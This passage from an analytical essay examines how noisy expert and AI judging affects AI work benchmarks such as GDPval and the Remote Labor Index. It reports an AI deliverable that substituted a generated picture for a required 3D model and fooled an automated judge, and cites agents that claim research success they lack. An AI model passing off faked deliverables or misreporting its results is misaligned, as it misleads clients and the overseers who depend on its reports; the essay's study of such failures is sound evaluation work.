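| One expert | 82% | 71% | 77% |
| Perfect grader | 100% | 82% | 91% |

On these assumptions, OpenAI's grader is somewhat less accurate than a single expert and could still gain 16 points of agreement. The last column shows that the same grader would appear five points better if OpenAI compared it with the majority of three experts, because the majority makes fewer mistakes than one expert. Agreement figures for other automated graders, such as the Remote Labor Index's automated judge, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of human verdict they refer to.

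The 82% ceiling depends on all comparisons being equally difficult. Suppose instead that every expert gets 42% of them right and guesses at random on the other 58%. Two experts would still agree 71% of the time (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5), but a perfect grader would also agree with an expert only 71% of the time, because it could not predict the guesses. As long as experts are never more likely to be wrong than right, the ceiling is between 71% and 82%. Real comparisons surely vary in difficulty, so it is probably not at either extreme.

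Experts may also make the same mistakes, such as missing the same wrong formula in an attractive spreadsheet. If the answer most experts favour is wrong on one comparison in ten, each expert is right only about 76% of the time, even though they agree with each other as often as before. If graders are judged by their agreement with experts, one that also missed the formula would look better than one that found it.

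### Why noise pulls win rates towards 50%

Mistakes affect the models' scores as well. If a model's work is truly better in a share $t$ of comparisons, experts will prefer it in a share

$$w = tq + (1-t)(1-q)$$

With $q$ at 0.82, a model that should win 87% of the time will win only about 74% (0.87 × 0.82 + 0.13 × 0.18). Because it should win most comparisons, judging errors turn more wins into losses than losses into wins. For a model that should win exactly half, the errors cancel out. Differences between models' win rates also shrink to 64% of their true size.

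Averaging more verdicts doesn't solve this, because nine comparisons per task make the 74% estimate more precise but don't move it towards 87%. Counting the majority verdict of three experts as a single result would raise it to about 81%.

A correction would need the experts' error rate, which varies by model. If experts were wrong 18% of the time on all work, even a model whose work was always worse would win 18% of its comparisons. GPT-4o won only 12.5%, so under this error model the experts must have been right about its work at least 87.5% of the time. This supports Patwardhan and colleagues' view that weak work is easier to judge. Applying the 82% accuracy rate to every model would therefore give wrong results, especially for models that nearly always win or nearly always lose.

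OpenAI usually reports the share of wins and ties together, so a score just above 50% is not yet parity with the human professionals. A model with 40% wins, 15% ties and 45% losses scores 55%, even though experts preferred the human work more often. If experts called ties 15% of the time and otherwise chose at random, the model would score 57.5%.

### If no answer is right

All this assumes that one of the two deliverables really is better. That's a fair assumption when one is a quote with a wrong price. But two well-made slide decks may differ only in how much is on each slide, and professionals may have different preferences about that.

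Suppose that on every task 82% of professionals prefer one deliverable and 18% prefer the other, and that all of them would choose the same way again. Two professionals picked at random would still agree about 71% of the time, so we can't tell from the figures whether professionals disagree because of taste or because some make mistakes. If the cause is taste, the 18% aren't wrong, and the automated grader's 75% is how often it sides with the majority rather than how often it is right. A grader that always sided with the majority would agree with 82% of professionals. A grader that knew each person's taste, like Hirota and colleagues' personalised ones, could do better.

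The win rate would also no longer need correcting. If 74% of verdicts favour the AI work, a randomly chosen professional has a 74% chance of preferring it on a randomly chosen task. A freelancer who doesn't know which client will open the file should care about that figure. The 87% would be the share of tasks on which most professionals prefer the AI work, which may matter more to a company choosing one design for a large audience.

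GDPval's verdicts presumably reflect mistakes, differences in taste and occasion noise. Having the same experts repeat their comparisons could measure the occasion noise, but it would be expensive because each comparison takes an hour or more. It also wouldn't separate taste from a mistake that an expert makes every time.

### Human-graded scores in 2026

Scores have risen quickly since the first results. OpenAI's public leaderboard uses blinded comparisons by experts in each field, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's newest published scores appear to be from April 2026, in *Introducing GPT‑5.5*.

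| Model | Wins or ties against human experts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

AI systems now produce work that experts usually like at least as much as a colleague's. Human deliverables won about 15% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, and noise in the verdicts would, if anything, make its lead look smaller than it is.

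The order at the top is less certain. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 1.9 points. Even with 1,980 independent comparisons for each model, that would be only about 1.6 standard errors, and comparisons on the same task are not independent. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version that OpenAI offers for greater accuracy, scored lower than the standard GPT-5.5. Experts may have liked its work slightly less, but chance could also explain the difference.

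The way ties are counted can matter more than such gaps. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. The gap between them is ten points on wins alone but shrinks to three when ties are included. Brand and Burnham prefer the combined figure because some human deliverables leave little room for improvement, so a tie is the best possible result.

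They also found that about 5% of the published tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that can search the web in 2026 can look up what happened. This affects too few tasks to explain the rise from 48% to 85%, but it gives newer models a small advantage over older models and the human experts.

OpenAI may have stopped treating GDPval as a leading measure. Its September 2026 announcement of a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists dozens of benchmark results but none for GDPval.

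### Scores from AI graders

Newer scores exist, but they come from AI models and are not on the same scale as the human verdicts. Replacing the judges can change a result considerably. Inspect Evals' *GDPval*, a free implementation of the benchmark, reports that GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting scored 47.3%, give or take 6.2 points, with OpenAI's automated grader. The same model scored 34.6%, counting ties, on OpenAI's human-graded leaderboard.

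A noisier grader would bring a low score closer to 50%, but not by enough to explain the whole gap. In the simple model above, a true win rate of 26% would be measured as about 35% by human experts and 38% by a grader that is right 75% of the time. The rest of the gap could come from the different tools GPT-5 had in the two runs, or from the grader, which was based on GPT-5, favouring GPT-5's work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader agreed less with experts about work by capable OpenAI models, and they cite earlier research in which language models preferred their own answers.

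Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval on the 220 published tasks. AI models do all the grading, mostly by comparing two other models' work. In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge and there was no human work in the comparison. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a panel of AI judges and set human performance at 1000 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. If one model is $d$ points above another, its expected win rate under the usual Elo formula is

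$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

GPT-5.5 scored 1531, which implies that it would beat the human work more than 95% of the time. Human experts rated its work as good as or better than the human work 84.9% of the time. The AI judges' rate may be higher because they are biased towards AI work, or because they make fewer random errors than people, which would move their win rates further from 50%. The model also had different tools and settings in the two tests. And the panel mostly compares models with similar ratings, so its estimate of the gap between GPT-5.5 and the human work depends on a long chain of comparisons between models.

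The current version handles noise more explicitly. Artificial Analysis fits its ratings with a statistical model called Crowd-BT, which in its usual form gives the probability that a judge prefers deliverable $i$ to deliverable $j$ as

$$\eta\,\pi_{ij} + (1-\eta)(1-\pi_{ij})$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ would win if the judge were perfectly reliable, and $\eta$ is the judge's quality. This is the win-rate formula above with $\eta$ in place of the experts' accuracy, so fitting it corrects for the pull towards 50%. Fitting can't remove a preference that all the judges share, such as one for longer documents.

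On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so any of the three could be the best. Artificial Analysis now sets the scale by fixing a DeepSeek model at 1600 instead of the human level at 1000, so these ratings can't be compared directly with June's or turned into a win rate against people.

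The system picks GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 to judge each comparison. Using judges from three companies reduces the effect of any bias towards a judge's own company's models, but doesn't remove it. That bias can't be the main factor in the ranking, however, because Meta and Kimi came second and third with no model on the panel.

Artificial Analysis has also removed GDPval from its overall index of AI models, after cutting its weight from 20% in June 2026 to 10% in a later version.

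An overall preference can hide what changed between two models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval, but about 90 points higher on AA-Briefcase, the company's own test of longer business projects. AA-Briefcase rates analysis and presentation separately, and Astra's analysis had improved while its presentation had got worse. Worse presentation might also explain the drop on GDPval, but so might reduced effort, since Astra took 24 steps per task there and Sol took 45. A single verdict per comparison can't show which explanation is right. Human experts could also judge accuracy and appearance separately, although the designers in Hopkins and colleagues' study gave very similar scores for usability and visual appeal when they rated them separately.

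## The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the work?

In GDPval, experts choose the deliverable they prefer, but a client can prefer one of two logos and still refuse to pay for either. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead has human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI system's work as the commissioned job. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the benchmark from whole freelance projects. When it came out in October 2025, evaluators judged the best system's work acceptable on 2.5% of projects.

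### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

Most of the 240 projects came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold the researchers past jobs, including the brief, the client's files and the work they had delivered. The projects include an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and a bathroom redesign. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, although half the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

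Evaluators had to be able to inspect every deliverable in a web browser, so most of the projects are video, images, audio or 3D models. Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing, partly because AI systems could already do many such jobs. The scores therefore apply to a hard and mostly visual part of freelance work.

An evaluator reads the brief, studies the freelancer's deliverable and compares the AI system's version with it. The evaluator then decides whether the AI work falls short, is as good as the freelancer's and would be accepted by a client, or would be accepted and is better overall. Either of the last two verdicts counts as a success. Three evaluators vote on each deliverable, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects that a majority judges successful.

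Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics that listed each project's requirements. They found that a deliverable could meet the listed requirements and still look unprofessional, especially in design, so they switched to a single overall verdict with a written reason. This lets evaluators reject bad work that meets the listed requirements, but each evaluator must decide how much a clumsy font or a missing file should count.

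The instructions are meant to limit these differences. Evaluators must take the view of a reasonable client and set aside their own preferences. If the freelancer's version has a minor flaw or omission, they should forgive the same fault in the AI version. Seeing the same accepted example probably makes evaluators more similar in how strictly they judge. It can't remove the influence of taste, because each evaluator still has to imagine what somebody else would accept.

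The standard is also stricter than acceptance in one respect, because the AI work has to be as good as the freelancer's. In the original study, an AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average to generate, while the median project cost $200. A client might accept a slightly worse logo at the lower price. That logo wouldn't fit neatly into any of the three verdicts, so two evaluators could agree about its quality and still vote differently.

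### Eleven minutes per verdict

Mazeika and colleagues describe the evaluators as "trained workers and subject experts", and Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, calls them "trained experts". Neither source gives the number of specialists or explains whether they judged work in their own field, such as an architect checking floor plans. Experts and laypeople can apply quite different standards, as the poets and students in Kaufman and colleagues' study did, so it would be safer to describe the verdicts as those of trained evaluators than as those of professional designers.

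The evaluators also know which deliverable came from an AI system. The freelancer's version is labelled as the reference, and the training covers typical AI faults, such as nonsensical text in images. The evaluators may therefore share a prejudice against AI work here too.

Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to reach a verdict, compared with more than an hour in GDPval. The researchers asked them to spend no more than 20 minutes. The Remote Labor Index uses three votes on each of 240 projects, so judging one AI system takes about 137 hours of evaluator time.

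Eleven minutes was probably enough to judge most of the work in 2025. Evaluators could reject a deliverable as soon as they found a fatal flaw, and many flaws were obvious. In a sample of about 400 evaluations, 17.6% of the deliverables had corrupt or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete. One system produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, which an evaluator could reject without any taste or expertise.

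Accepting a deliverable takes more work than rejecting one, because the evaluator has to check for every possible flaw. Most deliverables were rejected, so we can learn little from the average evaluation time about how carefully evaluators examined the few they accepted.

### Why 94.4% agreement says little

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on the automation-rate verdict, which they describe as high reliability. But the six AI systems in the original study passed only 1.75% of projects on average, and two evaluators who rejected every project without examining it would have agreed 100% of the time.

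The published figures allow a rough correction for chance, which is not in the paper. Assume that the 94.4% is the share of pairs of evaluators who gave the same pass-or-fail verdict, that three people judged every deliverable, and that the 1.75% is the share that won a majority. Three evaluators form three pairs. When they split two to one, two of those pairs disagree, so

$$\frac{2}{3} \times \text{share of split votes} = 0.056$$

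and 8.4% of votes were split. What remains unknown is whether the deliverables that passed had two votes or three. The two extremes are:

| | All passes unanimous | All passes two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Three evaluators accept | 1.75% | 0% |
| Two accept | 0% | 1.75% |
| One accepts | 8.4% | 6.65% |
| None accepts | 89.85% | 91.6% |
| One evaluator's acceptance rate | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 91.3% | 93.5% |
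| Chance-corrected agreement | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Chance alone would therefore produce 91.3% to 93.5% agreement. Correcting for this with the kappa formula gives a figure between 0.14 and 0.36, which is no better than the figure for a single graphic designer in Jeffries's study.

The evaluators agreed on nearly everything because they agreed about the failures. If one evaluator accepted a deliverable, a second evaluator chosen at random would have accepted it only 17% to 38% of the time, so there is much less evidence that they could agree on which work was acceptable.

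The corrected range depends on these assumptions. If 94.4% is the share of deliverables on which all three evaluators agreed, the range rises to between 0.22 and 0.46. It would also be higher if the researchers overturned some majority passes before publishing the 1.75%. The raw agreement figure may itself be slightly inflated, because Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions and checked evaluators' work until agreement reached at least 85% on a sample of projects.

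### Majority votes and audits

Poor agreement about individual deliverables does not make the 2.5% wrong. Suppose that all the disagreement came from independent slips in which an evaluator accepted work that deserved rejection. A slip rate $e$ of about 2.9% would produce the observed disagreement, since $2e(1-e) = 0.056$. A majority would then pass a bad deliverable with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 \approx 0.0024$$

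or less than once in 240 projects. Voting removes this kind of error very effectively.

Voting works less well if the evaluators make the same mistake. Three people who look at an attractive image and don't open the 3D file behind it will all vote to accept. So it was useful that the researchers also audited every deliverable the evaluators had rated at least as good as the freelancer's.

Rejections were checked less thoroughly. Two of the paper's co-authors judged one AI deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongful rejections. With no errors in 50 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, which is more than twice the best system's score. If 5.8% of that system's rejections were wrong, its true acceptance rate would be about 8%.

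The checks also bias the score downward, because they cover every pass but only a sample of the rejections, which leaves most mistaken rejections uncorrected. Even a score of 8%, though, would have meant that AI systems failed at most freelance projects in 2025. The main conclusion therefore did not depend on the evaluators agreeing about the few good deliverables, although any claim about which projects AI could do would have depended on that agreement.

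### Which failure is closer to success

When systems fail almost every project, their pass rates can't show which is slightly better. Manus, the leader in October 2025, passed six projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in last place, passed two. Even if Manus had passed the two projects Gemini passed and four more, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight between equally good systems.

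Evaluators therefore also compared pairs of AI deliverables. They judged which was closer to what a client would accept and which had higher overall quality, and they could answer either question with a tie. The judgment about acceptance decided the comparison if at least one deliverable had failed, and the judgment about quality decided it if both had passed. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, with the freelancers' work fixed at 1000.

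On these comparisons, evaluators gave the same answer 56.9% of the time and directly contradicted each other 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues compare the 56.9% with a chance level of 33%. But 33% is the lowest possible chance level for three answers, and it applies only when all three are equally common. If half of all answers were ties and the rest divided evenly between the two sides, chance agreement would be

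$$0.50^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.375$$

and the chance-corrected agreement would be 0.31. With 60% ties, chance agreement would be 0.44 and the corrected figure would drop to 0.23.

The low rate of contradiction has a similar explanation, because an evaluator who calls a tie cannot contradict anyone. In 37.2% of pairs, one evaluator called a tie and the other did not. If half of all answers were ties, both evaluators chose a side in only about 31% of pairs, and they chose opposite sides in nearly a fifth of those. That is respectable agreement for close calls between two failed attempts, but it falls short of Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that evaluators nearly always agree on the direction of a difference.

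The Elo ratings are better for comparing AI systems than for estimating how often clients would accept their work. Under the usual formula, Manus's rating of 509 implies that it would match or beat the freelancer about 5.6% of the time, but in direct comparisons it did so 2.5% of the time.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much higher scores for three newer models, led by Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Scores had risen again by November. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites comparisons published by Anthropic in which Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

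Scale AI states on its leaderboard that the automation rate has no confidence interval, but readers can calculate one by treating the projects as a random sample of similar jobs. Mazeika and colleagues write that they use a private set of 230 projects for scoring, but the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects only if the total is 240.

| System | Automation rate | Projects passed | 95% interval |
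|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 | 1% to 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 4% to 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5% to 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12% to 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 16% to 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 17% to 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35% to 48% |

The rises from 2.5% to 15.8% and then to 41.3% are too large to be explained by which projects were chosen for the benchmark. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are one project apart, so that choice could easily explain their order. The intervals account only for chance in the choice of projects, not for errors by the evaluators.

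Fable 5's score had already changed once. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reported it as 16.1%. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Counting the remaining 22 as failures would have given 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% fits 38 passes out of 240, which suggests that three of those 22 projects succeeded.

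Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from giving the AI systems more time, better tools and feedback, rather than from progress in the models themselves. In the original study, sessions in the computer-use environment had a default limit of one hour. By July, each system had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor where needed and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Brand and Burnham had suspected that the first tests understated what the models could do. A client who wants a finished video has no reason to care whether the model or its tools improved.

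It is also unclear who assigned the November scores. Scale AI's evaluators judged the July deliverables. If Anthropic used other evaluators or an automated judge, its scores might not be comparable with those from July.

### No newer figure for agreement

Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work improved, and suggested that more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations could compensate. There seems to be no newer measurement. The Center for AI Safety gave no agreement figure with its July results, and Scale AI still lists 94.4% on its leaderboard. Scale AI also attributes that figure to majority voting among three evaluators, which is confusing because a majority vote produces a single verdict, and measuring agreement requires at least two. Brand and Burnham noted in February 2026 that the number of judges in evaluations after the original paper was not public either.

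Raw agreement should fall even if the evaluators are as good as before. If each evaluator accepted 15.8% of deliverables and chance-corrected agreement stayed between 0.14 and 0.36, they would agree on only about 77% to 83% of verdicts. If they instead still agreed 94.4% of the time about a system that passes 15.8% of projects, chance-corrected agreement would be between 0.75 and 0.82, which is excellent. Raw agreement of 94.4% would therefore be strong evidence about the systems of 2026, although it is nearly worthless as evidence about those of 2025.

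The work has also become harder to judge. One project requires an engagement ring with a new centre stone, including a 3D model and realistic renders (computer-generated images of the model). The Center for AI Safety says Fable 5's ring is much better than earlier attempts, but looks unprofessional on closer inspection because the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, are crude and rounded. A jeweller would probably notice this at once, but another evaluator might miss it and accept the ring, particularly with a 20-minute limit.

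In the July results, systems did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, and if anything slightly better. The Center for AI Safety reasonably takes this to mean that the time a project takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, since a model can produce digital art in minutes but may struggle to transcribe a short piece of music. But if evaluators had the same 20 minutes for every project, they may also have missed more faults in the larger ones. Larger projects also have more faults to find, so the effect of size on acceptance could go either way. Recording how long evaluators spent on each accepted deliverable, and how often they disagreed about it, would help show which explanation is right.

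### An automated judge and a disguised render

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to judge the work instead. The agent opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI version. The developers adjusted one threshold until the agent accepted about the same share of work by four earlier systems as human evaluators had, which was 3.3%. They then applied the agent to two models they had not used to set the threshold.

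| | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems combined | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

The judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people passed 15, so people must have rejected at least 28 of those the judge passed. By the same reasoning, people must have rejected at least 25 of the 45 Opus 4.8 deliverables the judge passed.

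Matching the overall pass rate was a weak form of calibration. People had accepted about 32 of the 960 deliverables from the four earlier systems. An automated judge could match that rate by accepting 32 that people had rejected. If the judge responds mostly to how finished a deliverable looks, a threshold that suits crude work will accept a lot of polished but faulty work.

One of the July examples shows how this can happen. The bathroom project asks for realistic renders of the new design and the 3D model behind them. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a malformed shape with no surface textures. A client who approved the picture would have found no model of that bathroom in the files.

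Detecting the substitution requires opening the model and inspecting its geometry. The Center for AI Safety argues that automated judges fail here because they are bad at operating professional software, which is also one of the main weaknesses of the systems they grade. This convincingly explains the bathroom case, but it may not explain the whole overestimate. The newer systems had revised their work until an AI critic approved it or the budget ran out. An AI judge that misses similar flaws would tend to accept the work too, even when a human client would not.

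The same picture could fool human evaluators. They are trained to watch for a similar trick, submitting generated images when the client asked for editable vector graphics. Their viewing software can also display 3D models, but they have to think to open them.

The automated judge still ranked the systems well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human results. The announcement names only six systems in this comparison, and two were far ahead of the rest, so ranking them was not a hard test. The judge also scored Opus 4.8 less than one percentage point above GPT-5.5, a gap of about two projects. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge can track relative progress but can't measure how much work clients would accept. The main concern is that the error grew as the work improved, so a judge that was accurate on last year's models could make this year's progress look much faster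 than it was.

### Clients who pay and employers who use the work

No client accepted or rejected any of the AI deliverables in the Remote Labor Index. In most projects, a client had accepted and paid for the freelancer's version, which served as the reference, but the evaluators had to imagine how that client would react to the AI's version.

UpBench, a benchmark from Upwork, uses completed jobs that clients paid for. Expert freelancers break each job into acceptance criteria and check the AI work against them, which brings back the rubrics that Mazeika and colleagues abandoned. Payment shows that the job was real and that someone valued the human result, but not that the client would have paid for the AI version. Testing that would require delivering the AI work and seeing whether the client paid. Even that would be an imperfect criterion, because clients sometimes pay for work they dislike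 to avoid a dispute.

An employer can come closer to a real client's judgment by judging work it needs itself. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Research tasks at one organisation are very different from freelance video and design, so this result doesn't contradict the 41.3%. But the people who set Epoch's standard know what the work is for, which an evaluator with a stranger's brief has to guess.

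## What noisy ratings allow one to claim about AI capability

AI companies and researchers use expert verdicts to support four kinds of claim. The first is that one model does better work than another. The second concerns parity with professionals, as when Patwardhan and colleagues write that the best models are "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality". The third is that models lack an ability. For example, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, quote their Epoch AI colleagues' conclusion that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch". The fourth concerns the rate of progress, such as the Center for AI Safety's statement that the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index is "rapidly increasing".

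Claims that a model lacks a capability matter most for safety, because companies rely on them when choosing the model's safeguards. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of "functionally replacing rare expert talent" in weapons development. It also wrote that Claude Opus 5 is "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Companies can base such conclusions on many kinds of evidence besides expert ratings, but subjective ratings are common in safety work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* gives the example of testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour and then rate how risky the model is.

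### One model beats another

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 50.0% on "Internal Design Tasks", against 47.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35.8% for Claude Fable 5. It did not state who graded the work, how many tasks there were or how large the margin of error was. If each score is a share of tasks passed and the results are independent, the gap between Astra and Sol would be statistically significant only with about 2,800 tasks or more, while about 90 would be enough for the gap between Astra and Fable 5.

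Comparisons are otherwise the safest of the four kinds of claim. If the same judges rate both models, differences in how harshly they score cancel out, and random errors shrink the gap between the models without reversing it.

A preference for one model's style can still reverse a ranking. A general dislike of AI work does little harm because it lowers both models' scores. But if some judges dislike only model B's dense layouts, they will favour model A, and the result will depend on how many of them are on the panel.

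### A model matches professionals

Finding no difference doesn't establish parity, because a small or careless study seldom detects a difference even when one exists. To claim parity, researchers have to decide in advance how much worse the AI work could be and still count as equal, and then rule out anything worse than that.

Suppose a company defines parity with professionals as a win rate above 45%, counting each tie as half a win. It can claim parity only if the whole confidence interval for the model's win rate lies above 45%. Even if the true win rate is 50%, the company needs about 620 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of showing parity.

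Judging errors pull win rates towards 50%, which makes this limit too easy to meet. If experts pick the better work 82% of the time, a model whose work is truly better on 45% of tasks will win 46.8% of comparisons. The company should therefore set its limit at 46.8%, which would require about 1,500 comparisons. An error-prone panel makes parity easier to claim, so a company that wants to claim parity has little reason to improve its panel.

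The exact limit hardly matters for the best recent models, since experts preferred the human work to GPT-5.5's in only about 15% of GDPval comparisons. But Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI can do a whole job from start to finish.

### A model cannot do something

An absence claim needs an upper bound on how often the model could succeed. If a model fails all of $n$ randomly chosen tasks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is

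$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) recall in *We tried to automate Epoch* that their colleague Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February, and that AI failed all three tasks. Three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.

In the autumn, Hong and colleagues ran a larger test in which six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks, including graphic design and research planning. The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. For a single model, 11 failures in 11 attempts give an upper bound of 24% on its success rate. The tasks were also not a random sample, because Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do.

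These results still support Epoch's conclusion. An employee has to do the whole job, so a few genuine failures are enough to show that a model can't replace an employee. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder, because a single success may be enough to cause harm. To rule out a success rate above 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

That figure assumes that the judges never fail good work. If they wrongly fail a share $m$ of it, the bound becomes

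$$p_{\text{true}} \leq \frac{p_{\text{upper}}}{1 - m}$$

where $p_{\text{upper}}$ is the bound calculated from the verdicts. With $m$ at 30%, the 24% from 11 failures rises to 34%. If the judges fail half of all good work, ruling out a 1% success rate takes about 600 failures instead of 300. Work that the judges wrongly pass can be left out of this calculation, since allowing for it would only lower the bound. A person who wants to misuse a model can also try many times. At a success rate of 5%, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success.

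Harsh judging is therefore a safety problem, although it looks like caution. Researchers could measure $m$ by hiding professionals' accepted work among the AI deliverables and counting how much of it the judges fail. They could also have fresh experts re-examine a sample of the failures, as two of the Remote Labor Index's creators did. A separate group of testers also helps, because they may not share the first group's mistakes. Anthropic, for example, believes Claude Mythos 5 remains well below its human engineers, and reports that tests by METR, an outside evaluator, were consistent with that view.

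Researchers can sometimes measure a result directly instead of asking judges to rate it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. That figure doesn't depend on a judge's taste or severity, but it comes from a comparison with one human invention, so it can't show how often agents would match other human inventions. Owen and Bye's summary is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", which is a good reason not to judge research by the write-up alone.

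### Ability is rising at a certain rate

A claim about the rate of AI progress requires the judging standard to stay the same while the models change. This is difficult even for one person over a short time. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) judged eight entries in an AI safety competition, reading seven in one long evening and the last the next day. A script prepared as a check showed that Schipper's standard had dropped by three quarters of a level over that time. This is a small sample, but benchmark organisers who compare scores from different years seldom publish any such check.

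A simple model gives a rough sense of how much drift in evaluators' standards could change pass rates. If the quality of a system's work follows a bell curve, a pass rate of 2.5% means that the bar is about two standard deviations above the system's average. Lowering the bar by half a standard deviation would raise the pass rate to 7% even if the work stayed the same. Evaluators would have had to lower the bar by almost one standard deviation to account for the whole rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 15.8%, and by about 1.7 to account for the 41.3% published in November. Drift that large is hard to believe. But a shift of only 0.15 standard deviations could explain the gap between GPT-5.5 at 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3%, if different evaluators judged the two systems or the same evaluators judged them in different months.

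Researchers can measure drift by having evaluators judge some old deliverables again, undated and mixed in with new ones. This takes little extra work if the old files still exist.

Patwardhan and colleagues write that performance on GDPval is "improving roughly linearly over time", but a percentage can't keep rising linearly because it can't exceed 100%. Judging errors also keep win rates below 100%, even for a model whose work is always better. When scores on such a benchmark level off, the cause may therefore be judging error, and the models may still be improving.

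Even without rating noise, published results are often hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* that AI companies reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings. A rate can also lose its context when it is repeated. The Decoder's title *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* refers to freelance work in general, but the figure comes from 240 mostly visual projects, which the benchmark's creators chose partly because they were hard.

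### Why more tasks do not cure a small panel

Benchmark designers often respond to noise by adding tasks. This reduces errors that vary from task to task, but not errors that the judges repeat across tasks.

Say that designers differ in how much they like the typical style of an AI system. One gives it a win rate ten points higher than the profession as a whole would, another five points lower, and the standard deviation of these differences is 10 points. A panel of five will have an average liking that is off by

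$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

in a typical case. If the same five people grade everything, this error is the same after 50 tasks, 500 or 5,000. A system that should score 50% could easily score 55% with one panel and 45% with another. Hopkins and colleagues had about five judges in each of their design domains, so this is a realistic size.

The usual confidence interval also leaves out this error, because it treats only the tasks as a random sample, so its width shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated new panels by resampling the raters as well as the items. This raised the p-values, and significant results required larger budgets.

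GDPval's overall results are less exposed to the same error because it needs at least three experts in each of 44 occupations. If no expert grades for two occupations, that makes at least 132 experts, enough to reduce the error to 0.9 points. For a claim about a single occupation, such as film editing, three experts would leave an error of 5.8 points.

### Dividing a budget between judges and tasks

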